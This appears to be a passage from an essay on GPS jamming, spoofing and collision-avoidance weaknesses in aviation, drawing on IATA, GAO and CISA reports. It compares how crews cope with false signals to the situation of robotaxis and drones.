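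Data that aircraft record automatically are more dependable. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures include signal losses from any cause, so they don't measure spoofing. They do show the danger of treating interference as constant, because a safety case that used the 2021 rate would have underestimated the 2024 rate by half.

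GPS interference is spreading beyond war zones. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands, according to *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026).

### What false signals do in the cockpit

Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop receiving signals. Spoofing is harder to spot, and IATA warns that it sometimes triggers no cockpit alert at all. Many systems besides the navigation display use the satellite position or the satellite clock, so one false signal can have several effects:

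- The terrain warning system may order the crew to "pull up" when there is no danger, or stay silent when there is.
- The aircraft may broadcast a false position to controllers and other aircraft.
- The crew may lose text messaging with controllers, which relies on satellite time.
- The system that warns of a runway overrun may stop working.

The effects can outlast the attack. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at 850 km/h covers 425 kilometres in that time, so a crew may land without satellite navigation at an airport with no interference.

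False terrain warnings may do the most lasting damage. Airlines train crews to climb immediately when they hear "pull up" at night or in cloud, because a real warning leaves no time for discussion. A crew that has heard several false warnings on the same route may hesitate when one is real.

### Bulletins, procedures and older navigation

EASA has issued and repeatedly revised a safety bulletin that lists the affected regions, including the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. Under IATA's advice, the airline checks interference warnings before departure and makes sure the crew can use routes and approaches that don't need satellite navigation. In flight, the crew compares its position with ground radio beacons, the inertial system and the view outside, and checks it with air traffic control before troubleshooting. If necessary, the crew navigates by the beacons or follows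 headings from a controller with radar. Afterwards, it reports what happened.

Fallback navigation has worked in practice. According to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, spoofing near Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance. A good fallback should limit an attack's effect to delay, but keeping this one means continuing to pay for beacons that most flights no longer need.

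Better receivers will take longer because standards bodies are still developing requirements for them. These receivers would use several frequencies and several countries' satellites, so a spoofer would have to imitate more signals. IATA cautions that they cost more and may not withstand interference that covers the whole range of satellite frequencies.

Manufacturers are also collecting evidence from aircraft in service. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes software on Boeing aircraft that logs each symptom of interference and where it occurred, and sends the data to the company. IATA recommends that airlines set safety performance indicators for interference, and UL 4600 requires indicators of this kind for claims about driverless vehicles.

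A second report with the same main title, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), found that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks from spoofing and jamming or the possible remedies. The FAA also has no real-time detection for some of these threats, so it investigates after someone reports a problem. Officials attributed these gaps to the budget.

### A weakness in collision avoidance

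In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed two weaknesses in TCAS II, the system that tells airline crews to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS II queries nearby aircraft by radio and works out their distance from the time each reply takes.

An attacker with a programmable radio can send false replies that make a non-existent aircraft appear on the display, which may trigger an instruction to climb or descend. The timing must be precise, because an error of one microsecond moves the false aircraft by 150 metres. The other weakness lets an attacker imitate a ground station and set the system to its lowest sensitivity, which switches the instructions off. GAO's July report lists this kind of impersonation among the possible results of attacks on aviation systems, but adds that nobody has reported a successful cyberattack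 on an aircraft's electronics.

CISA said both attacks work in a laboratory but need very specific conditions, and judged them unlikely outside the laboratory. Airlines can remove the sensitivity weakness by installing a newer collision-avoidance system or a transponder built to a newer standard. The aircraft stayed in service even though CISA listed no mitigation for the false replies.

This is a public example of authorities accepting the risk that someone will deceive a sensor. They justify accepting it because the attack is difficult. That seems reasonable for now, since removing TCAS II would expose passengers to a much more likely danger. But the attack could become easier, as lidar spoofing has, so an aviation authority that accepts such a risk should say what would make it reconsider, as should a robotaxi developer.

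A sceptical pilot is also less help with TCAS than with satellite navigation. Airlines train crews to follow a TCAS instruction promptly, even if a controller contradicts it, because hesitation can cause a collision.

### What carries over to driverless vehicles

The table compares the two settings in general terms.

| | Airliner | Driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Who can doubt a false reading? | Two pilots with other instruments and a view outside | Software, and remote staff who see what the vehicle sends them |
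| Is there an outside check on position? | Often, from air traffic control radar | Rarely |
| How much time is there? | Often minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground | Usually seconds |
| How close is the attacker? | Often many kilometres away | Possibly on the pavement |
| What is the fallback? | Continue with other navigation | Slow down or stop, which may be what the attacker wants |
| Who hears about an attack? | The designer and, if it could be unsafe, the authority | The developer, if it notices |

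The most important difference between aviation and driving is how much time and distance there is to recover from an error. An airliner in cruise has kilometres of empty air around it, so the crew can lose track of its exact position for several minutes without harm. A robotaxi that misjudges its position by two metres may be in the wrong lane. Even a remote operator who distrusted the lidar immediately would probably be too late to prevent hard braking.

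The attackers differ too. IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference that disrupts civil aviation. Many of them are probably trying to mislead drones or missiles, and the airliners happen to be in range. Forces with that aim don't study an airline's procedures and change their signals to defeat them. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence that crews can cope with widespread interference, but weaker evidence about an attacker who wants a particular aircraft to crash.

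Only five American companies make large transport aeroplanes, so FAA engineers can examine each new design closely. A robotaxi company may also run just one or two models, so having few designs helps aviation less than one might expect. Robotaxi software is harder to review because it changes much more often.

Aviation's reporting system would transfer well to autonomous vehicles. EASA expects airlines to report security incidents to the aircraft's designer, who must tell the authority if the aircraft could be unsafe. European law also requires reports of any occurrence that poses a significant risk. When something goes wrong in service, the designer must also consider whether somebody caused it on purpose. A robotaxi developer could do the same for every unexplained stop. If developers shared their findings, a regulator could see, for example, that three companies had trouble at the same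 junction.

Developers of road vehicles should also be able to adopt aviation's practice of preparing a fallback that doesn't use the suspect signal. A vehicle that receives a false satellite position can use its map, wheel sensors and lidar instead, much as a crew uses beacons. But it has no equivalent of a radar controller who could check independently for a phantom car or an altered sign. Other vehicles and roadside sensors might provide that check, but the developer would have to show that an attacker couldn't deceive them too.

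### Drones

Aviation law applies to drones because they are aircraft, but a developer can also choose to write a safety case under UL 4600 for an autonomous one, adapting prompts written mainly for road vehicles. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* explains that the FAA's proposed drone rules would require manufacturers to protect equipment and networks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". If that term keeps its usual definition, the requirement would again exclude jamming.

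That exclusion is riskier for a drone than for an airliner, because a drone has no pilot looking out the window and may be flying just above a street. Spoofing can also defeat the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for keeping a drone inside a fixed area. If the guard takes its position from a false satellite signal, it can let the drone leave the area without malfunctioning. The safety case would need evidence that the guard has another source of position, such as a camera that recognises the ground below, and that the drone can land safely when the two positions conflict.
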